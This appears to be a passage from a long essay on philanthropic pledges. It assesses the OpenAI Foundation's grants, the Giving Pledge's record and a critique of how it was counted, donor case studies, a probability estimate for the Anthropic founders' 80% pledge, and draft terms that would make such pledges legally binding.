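The OpenAI Foundation told applicants in 2026 that their choice of AI tools would not affect its decisions. When it announced the awards, it added that grantees could use any AI product or none. A legal aid office, for example, can accept a grant and use Anthropic's Claude, or spend the whole grant on rent.

The selection rules still favour AI, because applicants had to show a "genuine interest" in learning about or using it. A charity that had studied AI and decided against it would have struggled to meet that test. OpenAI is also likely to gain some customers without asking for them, since many small charities already know ChatGPT. The Pittsburgh orchestra used it and said so in its application. But this is only mildly self-interested compared with Anthropic giving nonprofits free Claude credits.

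### Whether the grants bought goodwill

OpenAI named its advisers six days after charities and unions sent their petition to Bonta, California's attorney general. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, thought the timing suggested that the commission was only partly about philanthropy, because OpenAI needed Bonta's approval and the advisers lent it credibility. OpenAI had announced the commission a week before the petition, so the petition can't have prompted it, but the investigation that Bonta's office had begun by December 2024 could have. When the petition arrived, a company spokesman pointed to the commission as a sign that OpenAI was "doubling down" on the nonprofit's work, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

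The fund's timetable gives critics a stronger argument. Applications closed on 8 October 2025, the attorneys general approved the recapitalization on 27 and 28 October, and the Foundation announced the grants on 3 December. Nearly 3,000 charities were therefore waiting to hear whether OpenAI would give them money while the regulators were deciding. A waiting applicant has more reason to keep quiet than a group that has already been paid. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this timing or that any charity held back criticism, and PICO California stayed in the critics' coalition.

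Others objected to the list of recipients. Larks (2025) suspected that the aim was to reach as many politicians' constituencies as possible, in a post on an effective altruism forum titled *The OpenAI Foundation has announced its first round of grants*. A commenter, Erich Grunewald, called it the "most PR-optimized list of donations" he had ever seen but added that many of the charities do some good. The entry rules offer a more innocent explanation, because a fund that accepts only small and medium-sized local charities from across the country will end up with a scattered list whatever its motives.

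A more serious criticism in the same thread is that global health charities could have done far more good with the money. Limiting grants to the United States is hard to reconcile with a mission to benefit all of humanity. The commission had the same weakness, since it consulted Americans, mostly Californians. It acknowledged that AI affects the whole world and said it had started where its own roots were deepest. That is a fair reason to limit a first consultation, but a weak one for limiting two rounds of grants.

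Catherine Bracy of TechEquity called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", regardless of whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. Taylor did not reply directly to any of these critics. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits*, he said the fund reflected a commitment to a wide range of groups that strengthen communities.

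The second round of grants is the best evidence against the charge that the Foundation was buying goodwill. In 2026, after the attorneys general had approved the recapitalization, the Foundation promised another $50 million and awarded all of it. This suggests that the grants were more than a one-off payment to win regulators' approval. It doesn't rule out a public relations motive, since a company preparing for an IPO still wants to be liked. OpenAI probably made the first promise as early as it did because it needed approval.

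### How far this carries over to the $25 billion

The fund is modest evidence that the Foundation keeps specific promises. OpenAI named an amount, a closing date and a payment date, and the Foundation then chose recipients and published their names. The community grants are therefore better evidence that the Foundation will keep promises with deadlines than that it will fulfill the $25 billion commitment, which specifies only an amount.

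The fund is much weaker evidence that the Foundation can handle the larger sum. Spending $25 billion would take about 128,000 grants at the first round's average size, and more than 80,000 at the second's. The Foundation will need to make far bigger grants, mostly for research, and choosing a cancer laboratory or an AI testing group takes different skills from choosing a food bank. The fund also put no strain on the Foundation's finances, since both rounds together cost less than 0.1% of what the Foundation's stake was worth in October 2025.

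The fund provides almost no evidence about the Foundation's support for AI safety work. The commission had asked for independent safety research and for outside groups to attack AI systems to find faults, but neither open call listed such work as a focus area. The budget limit and the ban on university centres would also have excluded nearly all the researchers who received the nonprofit's superalignment grants in 2024. Vox describes the first grantees as groups like churches, food banks and after-school programmes. Their work is very unlikely to hurt OpenAI's sales, so funding it doesn't show whether the Foundation would pay for research that might.

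The resilience grants are the better test, but the Foundation has been less open about them. It named 163 community groups within four months of opening applications, but has not yet published a similar list for its June resilience package, which is larger than both community rounds combined.

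## What the record of billionaires' giving pledges suggests

Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge in August 2010 with 40 signatories, all American, who promised to give away at least half of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. Gates and Buffett described the promise at the time as a moral commitment, "not a legal contract", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bill Gates, Warren Buffett ask billionaires to pledge at least half*. By the end of 2025 the pledge had nearly 260 signatories, counting each couple or family once, according to Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025).

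Signatories can support any charitable cause, and The Giving Pledge's *Frequently asked questions* states that gifts to their own foundations and to donor-advised funds count. The organisation does not oversee its members or track what each has given, so outsiders have had to tally the giving.

### The 2025 count

The fullest recent count is in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025). They work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that eJewishPhilanthropy's *SURVEY SAYS* describes as generally critical of the policies behind extreme wealth. They already wanted higher taxes on billionaires when they began the count, but they published their data for others to check.

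Each signatory's score is their total giving divided by the sum of that giving and their remaining wealth. Someone who had given $3 billion and still had $7 billion would score 30%. The giving totals are estimates based on foundation tax returns, press releases and lists of large gifts.

| Group of US signatories | Number | Average share given | Gave at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died after signing, in any year | 22 | 43% | 8 |
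| Signed in 2010, alive and still billionaires | 32 | 17.8% | 1 couple |
| Signed in 2010, alive but no longer billionaires | 11 | Not given | Not given |

Only 14 of the 22 signatories who have died were among the original group that signed in 2010. Laura and John Arnold, the one living couple, had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

Of the 32 living billionaires, 29 were richer than when they signed, and the group's combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Signatories from 2010 had given about $206 billion in total, but roughly 80% of it went to private foundations and at least another $5 billion to donor-advised funds. More than half of the $206 billion came from Buffett and the Gateses. The other living billionaires had given at most about 13% of their wealth.

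### How far to trust it

The Giving Pledge replied that the count used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations, according to Lutz (2025) in Fortune. The first complaint is fair, because donor-advised funds don't disclose their donors and some signatories prefer to give anonymously. The second is wrong, because Collins and colleagues counted $164 billion in gifts to foundations.

Another weakness of the count is that it left out the people most likely to have kept the promise, which makes signatories look worse than they are. Seven of the 11 signatories who had stopped being billionaires did so largely by giving money away. David Green, co-founder of the craft retailer Hobby Lobby, gave away ownership of the company. If all seven gave at least half, the number of the 43 living signatories from 2010 who kept their promise would rise from one to eight.

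The formula also seems to count bequests twice, because it adds them to a person's wealth at death, which already includes them. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left her entire $4 billion to charity would score 50% instead of 100%. David Rockefeller scored about a third, but would score about 40% without the double counting. The researchers can't have used the formula for everyone, because they credited the hotel owner Barron Hilton with 77%, and the formula would give him 44%.

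A third problem is that the count values shares on the day they are given, which particularly affects donors whose shares grow fast. The venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife gave their foundation shares worth $34 million, mostly in companies such as Amazon and Google. Those shares grew so much that the foundation has made about $583 million in grants and still has $227 million. Valued on the day of the gift, the shares amount to 0.3% of the couple's wealth. Counting the grants and the remaining money instead would raise the figure to about 6%.

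Other choices in the calculation make the signatories look more generous. A gift to a family foundation counts in full even if the foundation pays out only a small part each year. The calculation also leaves out money that signatories move to their heirs before they die. For example, the aviation entrepreneur Albert Ueltschi put about half of his assets in trust for his heirs, and his will would have left nothing to charity if there had been no estate tax when he died.

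The figures also contain at least one plain error. Collins and colleagues report that the 22 dead signatories were worth a combined $43.4 billion at death, but that the 14 of them who signed in 2010 were worth $59 billion. The results for the dead signatories also add up to only 21 people.

Large estates can also take years to settle. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen died in 2018 with $20 billion, and by 2025 his foundation had received less than $1 billion of it. The Giving Pledge presents him as an example of someone who fulfils the pledge through his estate, but that is premature. Buffett counted as falling short in 2025, but his estate may still give away almost everything. When he died on 1 December 2026, he had given away at least $66 billion, about 30% of his fortune. IBTimes UK's *'Not Guilt, but Rather Gratitude'* (2026) reports that the rest of his shares, worth about $156.6 billion,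 should go to four family foundations by the end of 2034.

Between a third and a half of signatories probably keep the promise once their estates have settled. The sample is small, though, so even if the count of 8 in 22 is right, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 57%.

Signing the Giving Pledge may not make much difference to what people give, so their actual giving is a better guide than their signature. George Soros never signed and has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Warren Buffett, a signatory, while he was alive, according to Fortune (2026). An earlier review by The Chronicle of Philanthropy found no evidence that the very rich were giving more.

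### Five donors and how they gave

The percentages in this table use the same formula, with figures from 2025 or earlier.

| Donor | Estimated giving | Share of fortune | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Feeney | $8 billion | Nearly all | A foundation that closed in 2020 |
| MacKenzie Scott | $19 billion | 44% | Grants straight to charities |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $9.8 billion | 5% | A company they own, which funds a foundation |
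| Elon Musk | $8.4 billion | 2% | His own foundation, and donor-advised funds |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Unclear | Not meaningful | Grants paid for by his businesses |

Feeney made his money from duty-free shops and gave it away through a foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies. The foundation began spending its last assets in 2012 and closed in 2020, while he was still alive.

MacKenzie Scott received $38 billion in her 2019 divorce from Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, and signed the Giving Pledge that May. A little over a year later, she had given $1.7 billion to charities, which could spend it however they liked. Such grants need much less administration than research contracts, which probably helped her give so quickly. Fortune puts her total giving at $26 billion by July 2026, although her remaining wealth has kept growing.

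Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook, and Chan promised in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares. They move shares into the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a limited liability company they own, which sends money to a foundation when they want to make grants. A 2020 estimate put the company's assets at about $80 billion, but the company reports only $7.22 billion in grants. Between March and July 2025, the couple's fortune grew by $70 billion, seven times what they had given in fifteen years.

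Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has the same legal form. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that the owner of such a company keeps control of decisions and chooses what to disclose. The same would apply to a founder who used such a company for the 80% pledge.

In 2021, Musk sold more than $16 billion of Tesla shares and gave another $5.7 billion of them to his foundation. Collins and colleagues estimate that the gift saved him about $4.6 billion in tax. In some years more than 80% of the foundation's grants went to donor-advised funds, which hides the final recipients. Other grants went to a school his children attended and a charity his brother managed. According to press reports on its tax returns, the foundation has also missed the 5% payout requirement in several years, although it has an extra year to make up each shortfall.

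Bankman-Fried's giving, by contrast, failed because his businesses did. His FTX Future Fund, which began announcing large grants in 2022, depended on money from them. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised, though some recipients had already hired people. The Giving Pledge removed him in December 2022. An honest founder whose company fails could leave charities just as short of money, though probably without the fraud claims.

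### What seems to predict that a donor will finish

These cases are famous and unusual, so they can't prove what makes donors keep their promises, but they suggest some practical things to look for.

The most useful step is an early, irrevocable transfer of shares to a charity. It removes the temptation to wait, and the charity gains if the shares rise, as the Doerrs' foundation did. The charity also has to be willing to resist its donor. In 1997 the investor Carl Icahn gave one of his own charities $100 million of shares in American Railcar, then a private company. When he learned in 2005 that the company was preparing for an IPO, he got the charity to sell him the shares for the same $100 million, mostly on credit. They were soon worth $150 million. The charity earned interest on the loan but lost the gain, which an independent board would have tried to keep.

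Staff matter too, especially for someone who wants to fund research. Dustin Moskovitz, who signed the pledge in the same year as his Facebook co-founder Zuckerberg, built up Coefficient Giving with Cari Tuna. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL, though some of that came from other donors. Buffett's children will show how much more money experienced people can distribute. Each has managed a team of 20 to 30, and together their foundations had distributed more than $15 billion by 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett's Children Face Unusual Role in His Final Fortune* (2026). They now have about eight years to distribute ten times as much.

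A deadline helped Feeney's foundation finish spending its money, but a foundation whose assets keep growing must also spend fast enough to meet its deadline. In May 2025 Gates promised to give his foundation 99% of his Microsoft shares over twenty years, after which it plans to close. Those shares and the foundation's existing assets came to about $182 billion, and it planned to spend up to $10 billion a year. If it spent $10 billion a year and its assets grew by 7% a year, it would still have about $294 billion after twenty years. It would have to spend about $17 billion a year to finish on time. The Anthropic founders would face the same problem if they gave a fixed dollar amount each year while their shares rose.

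Public accounts are probably the weakest predictor of giving. Steve Case, who founded America Online, has a foundation whose tax returns show one grant of $10,000 over three years. The returns were public, but this didn't make the foundation give more. Public accounts are still useful because they let outsiders notice low giving before the donor dies.

### Smaller pledges and start-up founders

Several Anthropic founders made a smaller pledge long before they were rich. Members of Giving What We Can, a group founded in Oxford in 2009, promise to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report, says that Dario Amodei joined in 2010 as its 43rd member, while he was a student. At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees are members,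 including fellow founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark.

This is good evidence that some founders cared about giving when it cost them something. It is weaker evidence that they will give away 80% of a fortune, because giving away billions requires a series of large decisions, unlike the habit of setting aside a tenth of a salary each year. Bankman-Fried was also a member of Giving What We Can, until it expelled him. The group tells members that the pledge isn't legally binding and that they can withdraw if they can no longer keep it. A completion rate would be hard to measure, since members who stop giving may also stop reporting.

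There is even less evidence about start-up founders who promise shares before a sale or IPO. Many start-ups fail, leaving their founders with nothing to give, so a low total wouldn't necessarily mean broken promises. A useful comparison would include only founders who became rich. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

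### An estimate for the Anthropic founders

Anthropic's founders are like Giving Pledge signatories in that they could still leave their shares to their children, though the comparison is imperfect. It is a poor comparison for the OpenAI Foundation, because the Foundation is a charity and already owns its shares.

There are several reasons to expect the founders to do better than average:

- Three of them promised to give long before they had much money. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls discussing with Amodei which causes do the most good when both were doctoral students.
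- Giving away 80% would leave each of them with billions and wouldn't weaken their joint control of the company.
- Their employees have already given shares, so a founder who gave nothing would stand out at work.
- They think AI will change the world soon, which is a reason to give early.
- Some shares may already have moved. Financial Express reports that Dario Amodei votes 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, worth about $405 million on 23 November. It isn't clear who donated them, but he is the obvious candidate. They equal about 1.9% of his own holding.

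However, the founders have promised 80%, which is much harder to reach than half. They have set no deadline, they may live for many decades, and they haven't announced foundations or staff to handle the money. Zuckerberg and Musk show how little a technology founder can give while his shares are rising. Social pressure to give may also have weakened. The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times that the Giving Pledge had "run out of energy", according to Fortune (2026), and he may be right about its appeal to his own circle.

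The table shows four possible outcomes, each based on an earlier group or donor. It values the founders' 1.702 billion shares at about $149 billion, using the 23 November price. It counts shares as given when a charity, foundation or donor-advised fund receives them, including through a will. The three right-hand columns give different views of how likely each outcome is.

| Outcome | Share of holdings given | Value | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
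|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Zuckerberg and Chan so far | 5% | $7 billion | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Like the living 2010 billionaires so far | 18% | $27 billion | 35% | 20% | 10% |
| Like the average dead signatory | 43% | $64 billion | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| Pledge kept in full | 80% | $119 billion | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| **Average, weighted by likelihood** | | | **$42 billion** | **$70 billion** | **$91 billion** |

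The middle estimate is about 59% of what the founders promised, with a range of 36% to 76%. The 35% chance of full success is close to the rate for signatories who have died, assuming the reasons for optimism roughly offset the higher target. This assumption is a judgement, and readers who trust the founders more or less can change the percentages.

The amounts the seven founders give would also tend to rise and fall together, because they own shares in the same company. If Anthropic's share price fell by 80%, the middle estimate would drop from $70 billion to $14 billion even if every founder behaved as expected.

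Much less will arrive soon. The founders would transfer about $9 billion in the first five years at the average pace of the living 2010 billionaires, or about $60 billion at Scott's pace. A total of $10 billion to $30 billion by the end of 2031 seems plausible, given the sale restrictions on most of their shares.

Even that money might not reach working charities quickly. Suppose the founders transfer $4 billion a year for five years, $20 billion in total, to foundations and donor-advised funds. If those pay out 9.2% of their balance each year, the median rate Collins and colleagues found for living signatories' foundations, working charities would have received only about $4.9 billion after five years, ignoring investment growth. For a charity planning for the next five years, the $4.9 billion is therefore a far more useful figure than the $119 billion.

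Outsiders will be able to improve on these estimates while the founders are alive, because US securities rules require directors and senior officers of listed companies to report gifts of their shares within two business days. That covers at least Dario and Daniela Amodei. The hopeful column will be the better guide if all seven founders have irrevocably given a tenth of their shares by the end of 2028, and the cautious column will be better if none has made a large gift by then, more than a year after the last restrictions end.

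## How to write a pledge that binds

Six instruments are available to a founder who wants to be sure of giving away 80%, or to an attorney general who wants a promise to outlast the people who made it. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Cost to the donor | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Usually nobody | None, and no tax deduction | The donor changes her mind |
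| Board resolution | The board itself | None | A later majority repeals it |
| Signed agreement with a named charity | The charity, if it gave something in return or relied on the promise | Less freedom, and a deduction only as she pays | The charity won't sue, or the donor goes bankrupt |
| Term in an agreement with a regulator | The attorney general | The state must agree to any change | The attorney general doesn't sue, or agrees to weaker terms |
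| Irrevocable trust | The trustees, any named charities and the attorney general | She loses the shares, and may deduct only what she paid for them if they are unlisted | The trustees defer to her, or the shares crash before they sell |
| Completed transfer to a public charity | The charity, as owner | She loses the shares, but can deduct their market value up to a yearly limit | The charity holds the money for years, or sells the shares back to her cheaply |

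A public pledge letter relies on the donor being embarrassed to break it, and the people around her can change what embarrasses her. By March 2026, Peter Thiel had urged about a dozen signatories of the Giving Pledge to withdraw, according to *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as ‘Billionaire Backlash’ Grows* (Shibu, 2026).

A board resolution would be a good first step for the OpenAI Foundation, since the board could pass one at its next meeting. But it takes only six of the eleven directors to adopt a spending plan or to drop one a few months later. The Foundation could make the plan harder to drop by writing it into its corporate charter and requiring the attorneys general to consent to any change. As a charity, the Foundation gets no tax deduction for its grants, so it would give up only flexibility by making a binding promise.

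Regulators can usually impose a pledge term only on someone who needs their approval, so this route is not available for the Anthropic founders. A trust suits a founder who wants to commit her shares irrevocably before choosing recipients. Tax law generally treats a wholly charitable trust as a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule would apply.

The order isn't strict, because an agreement with a charity that is willing to sue binds more effectively than a term that an attorney general ignores.

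### Buffett's 2006 letters

Warren Buffett made the best-known equity pledge in the form of a signed letter. In June 2006, he signed letters promising five foundations $37 billion of shares in Berkshire Hathaway, the company he ran (Michigan Public, 2006). About $31 billion of that was for the Gates Foundation.

Buffett promised shares instead of dollars. He set aside 10 million Class B shares for the Gates Foundation, and would give 5% of them in 2006 and 5% of the remaining balance every year until his death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2006). He also set three conditions, which Fortune (2024) describes:

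- Bill or Melinda Gates had to stay active in the foundation.
- His gifts had to keep their tax treatment as charitable donations.
- The foundation had to spend the value of each year's gift within the year, on top of the 5% of its assets that the law already required.

The spending condition allowed the foundation to carry extra spending forward and make up a shortfall later, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Warren Buffett Has Given $50.7 Billion Toward Historic Multibillion-Dollar Pledges* (2023). Buffett did not restrict which causes the foundation could fund.

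Anyone could check whether Warren Buffett was keeping to his schedule. Berkshire split its Class B shares fifty for one in 2010, which turned the 10 million shares he had pledged into 500 million. Under the 2006 formula, the 2025 gift should have been 9,433,840 shares, and Berkshire Hathaway (2025) announced 9,433,839.

The formula's weakness is that giving 5% of the remaining shares each time never gives them all away. After twenty gifts, Buffett still owned 36% of the shares, or about 179 million. In 2006 he wrote that he would soon make a will to continue the commitment after his death. But in 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the Gates Foundation had "no money coming after my death", according to ABC News' *Warren Buffett donates again to the Gates Foundation*.

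In July 2026 Buffett also stopped his lifetime gifts to the Gates Foundation, although he had written in 2006 that he was "irrevocably committing" to make them every year for life. He gave 12 million shares to four family foundations. The Gates Foundation had been due nearly $4.5 billion that month, according to Financial Express' *Warren Buffett leaves Gates Foundation out of annual charity gifts* (2026). Bill Gates's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had damaged his reputation by then. Buffett called the association "distasteful" but said his main reason was growing confidence in his children, according to IBTimes UK's *Warren Buffett Gives $5.5B to Family Charities* (2026). Neither reason was among the conditions in his 2006 letter, and a year before he stopped the gifts he had confirmed that those conditions were all still met.

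The Gates Foundation might have had a legal claim, because Buffett's letter had encouraged it to count on the money and expand its work permanently. Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, told Stempel (2026) that it was unclear whether the promise bound Buffett, but that this encouragement could support a claim if the foundation had relied on it and lost out. The claim would be small compared with the pledge. Buffett had promised yearly gifts only for his lifetime and died that December, so he missed one gift of about 9 million shares. The other 170 million shares depended on a will he had only said he would write. The foundation thanked him and described itself as financially strong, which doesn't suggest it was preparing to sue.

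Even so, the Gates Foundation received nearly $48 billion under the pledge, valued when each gift arrived, from shares worth about $20 billion in 2006. Buffett redirected what he withheld from the foundation to other charities. His later plan for the remaining shares had a closing date, which the 2006 letters lacked.

### Whether the Founders Pledge agreement binds

Founders Pledge is a charity that asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they earn when they sell their companies. According to its profile on the recruitment site CharityJob, *Founders Pledge*, it asks founders "to legally commit to giving", and they have pledged more than $600 million in total.

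Donors who haven't picked a cause can name Founders Pledge, which is itself a charity, as the recipient in the meantime. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended this arrangement to the founders he backed. *YC and Founders Pledge* (Altman, 2016) explained that they could sign away a portion of their equity and work out the recipients later. The OpenAI Foundation could use the same method now, so not having chosen its causes is a poor excuse for leaving its commitment unenforceable.

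Whether the agreement binds the founder probably depends on where she lives and how she signs. In England, a promise made in a deed, a formally signed and witnessed document, is binding even if she gets nothing in return. An American court would usually look for consideration, meaning something given in exchange for the promise, or for reliance on the promise. Founders Pledge does research and paperwork for its members, and a court might accept that as consideration if the founder made her promise to get it. Her statement that she means to be legally bound would help, but in most states it wouldn't be enough on its own.

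Making a pledge depend on a sale is a separate weakness. A founder who promises a share of her sale proceeds owes nothing until she sells, so an Anthropic founder could keep all her shares for decades after the IPO without breaking such a promise. Founders Pledge also has the usual reason not to sue, since the entrepreneurs it recruits talk to one another and a lawsuit could deter others from pledging.

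Several American universities run separate, nonbinding schemes under nearly the same name. Columbia Business School's *What is the Founders’ Pledge?* tells donors that their pledge "is not legally binding", and Chicago Booth's *Founders Pledge Frequently Asked Questions* calls its version a "nonbinding declaration of intent", with the amount to be decided later.

### The $25 billion, redrafted

The OpenAI Foundation and California's attorney general could amend their 2025 memorandum to include the following terms. OpenAI Group would also have to sign, because a private company can block transfers of its shares.

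1. The Foundation will pay $25 billion to organisations that neither it nor OpenAI Group controls. Only money or shares that have reached the recipient count. Credits for AI products don't.
2. It will pay at least $1 billion in 2027 and $3 billion in each year from 2028 to 2035. If 5% of its stake in OpenAI Group is worth less than the year's minimum, it will pay the 5% instead, and later deadlines will move back to match.
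3. At least $5 billion will go to AI resilience by the end of 2029, including $1 billion for AI model safety. At least $250 million of that $1 billion will pay for alignment research.
4. The model safety money will go to a grantmaker whose board neither the Foundation nor OpenAI Group appoints. The grantmaker must spend it within five years, apart from any part it uses to endow independent testing.
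5. By 31 March each year, the Foundation will publish every grant with its recipient, its purpose, the amount approved and the amount paid.
6. The Foundation may carry up to a fifth of a year's minimum into the next year. If it misses by more, it will transfer OpenAI shares worth the whole shortfall, plus 5% interest, to an independent charity named in the agreement within 90 days. The attorney general can enforce this in court.

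The yearly minimums add up to exactly $25 billion. They would be easy to meet, since $3 billion is about 1.1% of the Foundation's stake at the November 2026 valuation. The 5% alternative would replace the $3 billion only if the stake fell below $60 billion, a drop of 78%.

The $5 billion for resilience is a judgement, and somebody who believes the OpenAI leaders' predictions about AGI could fairly ask for twice as much. Setting a figure matters more than its exact size, because without one the Foundation could meet the whole commitment with medical grants.

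### The 80% pledge, redrafted

Each Anthropic founder would sign a separate agreement with a public charity, such as the sponsor of her donor-advised fund. An average founder owns about 243 million shares, so her agreement might read as follows.

1. The founder will give the charity 194.4 million Anthropic shares, adjusted for any split. Selling other shares doesn't reduce this number.
2. She will transfer at least 21.6 million shares in each year from 2028 to 2036.
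3. The charity will approve grants lasting several years because of this promise. The founder intends the promise to bind her and her estate.
4. She may choose another public charity to receive future shares, but not a company or foundation that she controls.
5. Whichever charity receives the shares will pass their value on to working charities within five years.
6. At least 2% of the shares will fund AI model safety through a grantmaker that no Anthropic founder or employee controls.
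7. The charity will publish the shares it received and the grants it paid each year.
8. If the founder misses a date, she owes the missing shares plus 5% interest. If the charity hasn't claimed them within six months, a second named charity may claim them for itself.

The fixed number in the first clause removes the ambiguity between pledging "wealth" and pledging "equity". Equal instalments avoid the slow delivery of Buffett's formula, which would transfer only about 72 million of the 194.4 million shares in nine years. The start date allows for sale restrictions that may last until November 2027.

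The third clause is meant to satisfy a court, and it works only if the charity actually approves such grants. The eighth gives someone else a reason to sue if the first charity is afraid of offending its donor. Both drafts require interest rather than a fine because courts often refuse to enforce penalties in contracts.

Across all seven founders, two percent for AI model safety comes to about $2.4 billion at the 23 November price, even though that share sounds stingy. Ten percent would be about $12 billion, probably more than the field could use well in nine years.

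### What tight terms can get wrong

A donor who gives on a fixed schedule may give away shares just before they rise sharply. According to a Berkshire Hathaway release, Buffett calculated in 2021 that his gifts to five foundations had been worth $41 billion when he made them and would have brought the foundations $100 billion had he waited. He left open whether waiting would have been better for society. The comparison leaves out whatever the grants had achieved by then, and the gap is so large only because Berkshire's shares did well. AI shares could just as easily fall, and a charity that had already sold its shares would then be better off because of the schedule.

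A fall in the share price makes a pledge of dollars harder to keep than a pledge of shares. The Anthropic founder would owe the same number of shares at any price, and her charity would bear the loss. The OpenAI Foundation would have to sell more shares at the lower price to raise $3 billion, which is why its draft has the 5% alternative.

Deadlines can also lead to poor grants. The Gates Foundation faced this risk when preparing for a possible windfall from Buffett's estate. Some of its grantees already had as much money as they could use, and staff reportedly floated a savings bank that would give every child in the world thousands of dollars, according to Stern (2022), in *What Will Happen to Warren Buffett's Fortune After His Death?*. That idea might be reasonable, but it seems to reflect a shortage of plans for the money. In the redraft, resilience funding is most at risk because the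 field is small and its deadline comes first. The grantmaker's five extra years reduce the risk for the model safety money. If there still weren't enough good projects, I would rather the attorney general extend the deadline than have the Foundation make weak grants.

Needs and recipients change. A donor who learns something troubling about a charity should be able to stop funding it, even after signing a pledge. Buffett's letter gave him no proper way to do that, so he broke his promise. A clause like the fourth in the founder's draft would have let him keep it by moving the shares to another charity. The Foundation could get the same flexibility from a review in 2029, when the attorney general could agree to move unspent model safety money if governments were by then paying for independent testing.
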